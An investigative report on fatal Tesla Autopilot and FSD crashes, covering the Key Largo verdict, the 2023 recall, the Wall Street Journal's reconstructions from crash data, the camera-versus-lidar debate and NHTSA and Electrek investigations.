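The hacker turned the data into a video of what the software had detected. In it, the car detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116, and it plans a path straight through the Tahoe. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, told the jury this was "amazingly helpful" because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been looking. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lawyer, argued that it showed the car could detect the danger but gave no warning.

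The distances support Schreiber's argument more than Smith's. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3, which gives a person almost no time to act, but a computer reacts faster. With brakes as good as the Post assumed for Banner's car, a Tesla could stop from that speed in about 130 feet, so full braking at the first detection might just have been enough. That is the best case, and the plaintiffs' own engineer never concluded that the emergency braking should have triggered. Smith's argument has better support in McGee's testimony, where he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds.

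The jury deliberated for less than a day and found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

The dispute over the data may have influenced that result. Plaintiffs' lawyers called Tesla's conduct intentional, and Smith called it "clumsy". In her ruling three months before the trial, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information" or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. She called the lapse a "negligent failure" and ordered Tesla to pay the costs it had caused the plaintiffs. A Florida judge found wilful misconduct by Tesla in October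 2025, but according to Electrek's report, that ruling concerned a different fatal crash. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* later attributed the finding to the Key Largo case, apparently by mistake.

In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that evidence about the data, Musk's public statements and other accidents had prejudiced the jury. It also argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Bloom denied the request in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

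Business groups support the appeal. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a limit on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups argue that none of these was standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms. This argument is serious because Florida law judges a product by the technology of its day. It is weakest on the first two features, because the NTSB had already urged Tesla to limit where Autopilot could be used and to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

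The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since. Tesla has meanwhile settled several other suits over fatal crashes, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*.

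### The December 2023 recall

Two days after the Post's article, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver when Autosteer is used outside controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not restrict Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

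Cummings testified that the update would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because a driver with McGee's record would probably have been under suspension that day. The update seems less likely to have saved Banner, who had Autosteer on for only ten seconds.

The recall appears to have resulted from NHTSA's investigation rather than the Post's article, though PBS had Siddiqui on air that week to discuss the article and the recall together. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, and it analyzed crashes only up to August 2023. Bloom's order describes the recall as Tesla's response to the agency's preliminary findings. Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December, five days before the article came out, according to its filing.

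NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough, and in April 2024 it opened a new inquiry, partly because owners had to opt in to some of the update and could easily reverse it. It asked Tesla how the company had developed the update and tested its effect on drivers' behavior. In a letter to Tesla, the agency counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In 14 of them the car had hit something head-on or the driver had switched off Autosteer without meaning to, the same kinds of crash that had led to the recall.

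## The Wall Street Journal's reconstructions from video and car data

For Banner's crash, the Post could use a data log that the NTSB had already published, but the Wall Street Journal had to obtain video and data from crashed Teslas itself. It used them to find out what the software had detected before impact, and in July 2024 it concluded that Tesla's heavy reliance on cameras was putting the public at risk. The crashes it examined are good evidence that Autopilot can miss a large stationary object in the road, but much weaker evidence that the reliance on cameras is the reason.

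### The police crash in Texas

The Journal's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Analysis*, a video from August 2023, reconstructs a crash in Montgomery County, Texas, on 27 February 2021. Police had stopped a driver on a highway at night when a 2019 Model X on Autopilot ran into their vehicles at 54 mph. The crash injured five officers and hospitalized the driver they had stopped. According to police reports, the Tesla's driver was intoxicated. The Journal had the Tesla's dashcam footage, part of its data log and video from a police body camera.

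The driver switched on Autopilot about four minutes into the trip, at 64 mph. Less than two minutes later he got his first warning to hold the wheel, and by the time of the crash he had received 150. Autoblog reported that they came within 34 minutes, while the Journal's video spreads them over a 45-minute drive. The shorter figure may be the time Autopilot was on. That averages one warning every 14 to 18 seconds across the two figures, so he can't have held the wheel firmly for long between warnings.

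According to the log, the driver responded to every alert, although a headline at CarExpert, an Australian site, said he ignored them. Each time, a slight turning force on the wheel was enough to keep Autopilot on. Tesla's software locked out drivers who ignored its warnings, as it had often done to McGee before the Key Largo crash, but it evidently did not penalize a driver for needing 150 warnings if he responded to them.

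Earlier in the trip, the software had recognized one vehicle about 120 yards ahead and tracked another that merged 70 yards ahead. Near the end, the car approached emergency vehicles at the side of the road. They were not in a lane, so Tesla had not designed Autopilot to treat them as obstacles. Seconds later, there were police cars in the lane. The Journal reported that the software detected something in its path only 2.5 seconds and 37 yards (34 metres) before the crash. Autopilot started to slow the car and then disengaged.

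The 2.5 seconds and the 37 yards don't agree. At a steady 54 mph, a car travels 66 yards in 2.5 seconds and covers 37 yards in 1.4 seconds. A car that had braked to 54 mph by the moment of impact would have traveled even more than 66 yards in 2.5 seconds. Perhaps the time and the distance come from different entries in the log, or the software misjudged the distance. The Journal did not explain the difference.

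The detection distance matters because the Journal concluded that the software detected the police car too late to avoid the crash. With the braking performance the Post assumed for Banner's car, a Tesla needs about 33 yards to stop from 54 mph and 46 yards from 64 mph, the speed the driver had set earlier. If the software detected the police car at 66 yards or more, immediate full braking would have prevented the crash. At 37 yards, full braking might just have prevented it from 54 mph, but not from 64 mph. So the car may have braked too gently as well as too late.

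Experts who watched the footage told the Journal that the flashing lights had created a hazy image, which the software probably did not recognize as a stopped vehicle. NHTSA was investigating 16 Tesla crashes with emergency vehicles at the time. The Journal obtained reports on eight of them, and the lights had been flashing in at least six. This only weakly supports the theory, since emergency vehicles that stop on a highway usually have their lights on. Tesla updated the software in 2021 to detect such vehicles better, but one of the 16 crashes happened after the update.

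The five officers sued Tesla, which denied their claims and blamed the driver. He was drunk and carries much of the blame, but Tesla's check on his attention worked as designed for the whole trip and never stopped him from using Autopilot.

### Matching redacted reports to state records

By July 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,000 crashes to NHTSA, with the narratives redacted. The Journal's July 2024 video describes how its reporters got around the redactions. They worked in roughly these steps:

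1. They gathered crash reports from individual states. Such a report normally includes a police officer's account of what happened, which is what Tesla's redactions hide.
2. They matched the state reports to Tesla's federal ones. The Journal did not say which details it compared, but the federal spreadsheet leaves the place, the month, the model and most of the vehicle identification number visible, and police normally record all of these.
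3. They sorted the matched crashes by what the car had done.
4. For a few crashes, they also obtained video or data from the car and asked experts to analyze it.

The Journal reconstructed 222 crashes. In 44 of them (20%), a Tesla on Autopilot veered suddenly. In another 31 (14%), it failed to stop or yield for an obstacle ahead, and these crashes accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths. The Journal did not discuss the other 147 crashes, two-thirds of the sample, in its video. Other drivers probably caused some of them, as NHTSA found for some crashes in its own set.

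The 222 crashes are about a fifth of those Tesla had reported. The reporters could match a crash only if the police had written a report and the state had released it, so the sample probably leans towards serious crashes and states with open records. The percentages may be quite different for the other crashes.

The 44 sudden veers also warrant some caution. Police mostly have to rely on the driver's account of why a car left its lane, and a driver may prefer to blame the software. NHTSA, which had data from many of the cars, attributed more than a quarter of the 956 crashes it reviewed to slippery roads or to drivers who had unintentionally switched off Autosteer. Both would look like a sudden veer in a police report. The evidence for the failures to stop is stronger, because NHTSA's 211 frontal collisions show the same problem and are better documented.

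### Two crashes into wrecked trucks

At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, Steven Hendrickson, 35, was driving his Model 3 to work through Fontana, California, with Autopilot on. The car hit an overturned semi-truck, and Hendrickson died. The Journal obtained video and partial data from the crash, and one of its experts suggested that Tesla had never trained the software on pictures of an overturned double trailer. Some of the truck's lights were on, but in unusual positions. The expert said the software "just didn't know what it was", but that a person would have understood that something big was blocking the road.

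Tesla replied that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started braking before impact. The number of warnings is hard to interpret, because they depend on the steering wheel and not on what is ahead, and the Texas driver had received 150 and obeyed them all. Tesla's statement, as the Journal reported it, doesn't cover whether Hendrickson ignored any warnings or how long before the crash the last one came. The braking is more informative because, if Tesla is right, the car did eventually detect an obstacle, though only the full data could show how early.

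Hendrickson's widow, Janelle, told the Journal that he had trusted Autopilot with his life and that it made him worry less on his long drives across Southern California. She sued Tesla. When the Journal published its video, her lawyers had been waiting more than a year for the car's data, which Tesla said it was still gathering. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs got the collision snapshot only after a hacker had found it on the car's computer.

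Her case was due to go to trial in 2025. *Tesla on Trial*, an online list of lawsuits against the company, includes it, but no verdict or settlement appears to be public. Tesla has settled a similar case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who was driving a Model S in California in 2023 when it hit a fire truck. The truck was blocking lanes with its emergency lights on. The settlement came less than two months before a trial set for October 2026, according to Carscoops. Data reportedly showed that Mendoza Martinez had kept contact with the steering wheel.

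The other crash the Journal examined closely also happened in 2021, near Los Angeles, and for this one it had the raw data. Tesla says it gives drivers hundreds of data points, timed to the millisecond, but these don't include Autopilot's decisions, which are stored on the car's internal computer. A man who salvages wrecked Teslas told the Journal that he sends spare Autopilot computers across the country to a hacker, who extracts the contents. The Journal also got its data on the Los Angeles crash from an anonymous hacker.

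A wrecked pickup truck stood in the road. When it came into view, one of the Tesla's cameras detected it and another did not. The car got closer without recognizing the obstacle and hit it at full speed.

John Bernal, a former Tesla employee, offered misaligned cameras as an explanation. He had joined the company in 2020 to label cars, pedestrians and lane lines in images used to train the software, and he noticed that the cameras were often out of alignment. One camera could show a truck in the right place while another showed it six feet further ahead or five feet up in the air. The software has to combine these views into one picture of the road, and small errors in a camera's angle are enough to spoil it. If a camera points one degree off, an object 300 feet away will appear about five feet from its true position.

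Misaligned cameras could explain the crash, but a simpler possibility is the normal disagreement between Tesla's three front cameras, which have different fields of view. A distant object that is large enough to recognize in the narrow view may be only a few pixels wide in the broad one. Bernal was also describing clips he had labelled, not this car. Tesla fired him in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, and has not commented publicly on why.

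### Cameras, radar and lidar

The Journal explains these crashes partly by how the software learns. Engineers train it on many labelled examples, and it may fail on objects that are rare in them, such as a truck lying on its side. A Tesla's abilities change only when the company retrains the software and sends out an update, though many people think the car learns from such experiences as it drives.

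A sensor that measures distance directly, such as lidar, would be a safeguard. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the distance to thousands of points around the car, so an overturned trailer appears as a solid surface across the lane even if the software can't identify it. Few driver-assistance systems on American roads in 2024 had lidar, and most used cameras and radar. One of the Journal's experts therefore exaggerated the difference by contrasting Tesla with other driver-assistance cars that have cameras, radar and lidar.

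At least two of the three main crashes the Journal examined involved cars with radar. The Journal reported that the Model X in Texas had radar. Hendrickson's Model 3 almost certainly did too, since he died in early May 2021 and Tesla announced only that month that it would drop radar from the Model 3. Neither crash can show what happens when a car relies on cameras alone.

Radar probably didn't help because it has trouble distinguishing a stopped truck from other stationary objects. The truck approaches at the car's own speed, but so do signs, bridges and guardrails, and the radars in these cars could not make out shapes well enough to tell them apart. If the software braked for every stationary echo, the car would keep stopping for overpasses, so engineers make it discount many of them and rely mainly on the cameras to detect stationary obstacles. The crashes are therefore a stronger argument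 for lidar than for the ordinary radar that Tesla gave up.

The Journal also had no comparison group, so it could not show that other makers' cars hit stationary obstacles less often. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) also describes crashes into stopped vehicles, by cars using openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners add to other makes of car. But openpilot relies heavily on cameras too, so these crashes don't settle the question.

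One driver was drunk, and Hendrickson had apparently kept his hands off the wheel often enough to get 19 warnings. Inattention explains why nobody corrected the software's mistake, but not why the software made it. The number of deaths therefore depends on how well a car keeps its driver watching as well as on its sensors.

Elon Musk's case for cameras is partly about cost. In a clip that the Journal used, he calls lidar unnecessary and compares adding it to having "a whole bunch of expensive appendices". He has long argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. According to an AI-generated summary on the Chinese portal Sina, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), he also thinks that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict. That is a real problem with a crude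 radar that reports an obstacle at every bridge, but a weaker objection to lidar, which can measure the bridge's height.

Musk seems to have been less certain in private. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek, reports that he overruled engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He later wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no good enough radar existed. Such radars are now widely available.

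NHTSA has since found better evidence against relying on cameras alone, although it concerns FSD, not Autopilot. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software missed the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. The agency found more similar crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar would be more useful in these crashes than in the Journal's, because it works through glare and dust and is good at tracking moving vehicles.

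One of the nine crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023. Her daughter sued Tesla and recently settled, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Tesla started working on an update to the warning software in June 2024, one day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

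In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, the step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Just Auto reported that the agency was looking at six more crashes. In July NHTSA sent Tesla questions about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Neither the document nor Tesla's answer, which was due on 12 August, appears to be public.

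In the same letter, NHTSA asks for the kind of evidence the Journal lacked. It wants any tests of the system in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, the distances at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the miles driven each month with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand. It also asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk are accurate, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

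### Electrek's search for fatal crashes

In September 2026, Electrek began publishing its own matches between Tesla's redacted reports and known crashes. It looked only for fatal crashes and used local news coverage instead of the state crash reports the Journal had used. Besides the details the Journal could use, the federal reports give the time of the crash in Coordinated Universal Time. Lambert writes that Electrek converts this to local time and compares it with the time the police gave. It then confirms the city, the car and the death, and checks that no other crash that month fits.

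By 15 October Electrek had confirmed nine fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents, with no mention of Autopilot or FSD. In Moraine, Ohio, where a motorcyclist died, the news reports had not identified the car as a Tesla. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more from "an ongoing investigation", presumably Electrek's.

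The matches look reliable, because a fatal crash is unlikely to match the model, city and time by coincidence. In one case that also served as a test, Electrek had noticed news of a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, that was missing from the federal data, and NHTSA's next release listed it with driver assistance engaged.

The matches provide limited information about the software. Four of the nine cars left the road or crossed a median, three crashed at intersections, and two were the cars that had stopped in freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona. None ran into a stationary vehicle, the type of crash that the Journal emphasized. Electrek infers that the car in Batavia, Illinois, was on FSD because it was turning left at an intersection, which Autopilot doesn't do. That inference is reasonable, but the product remains unknown for most of the other cars.

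The cause is usually unknown too. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road at 104 mph and hit a park pool, killing the 23-year-old driver. Police thought he might have had a medical episode. Drivers can't set Autopilot that fast, so he was probably pressing the accelerator, or the system had switched off in the 30 seconds before the crash, which still counts as "engaged". Electrek has filed public-records requests with the agencies that investigated the crashes, partly to learn whether Tesla gave the police its raw data or only its own interpretation.
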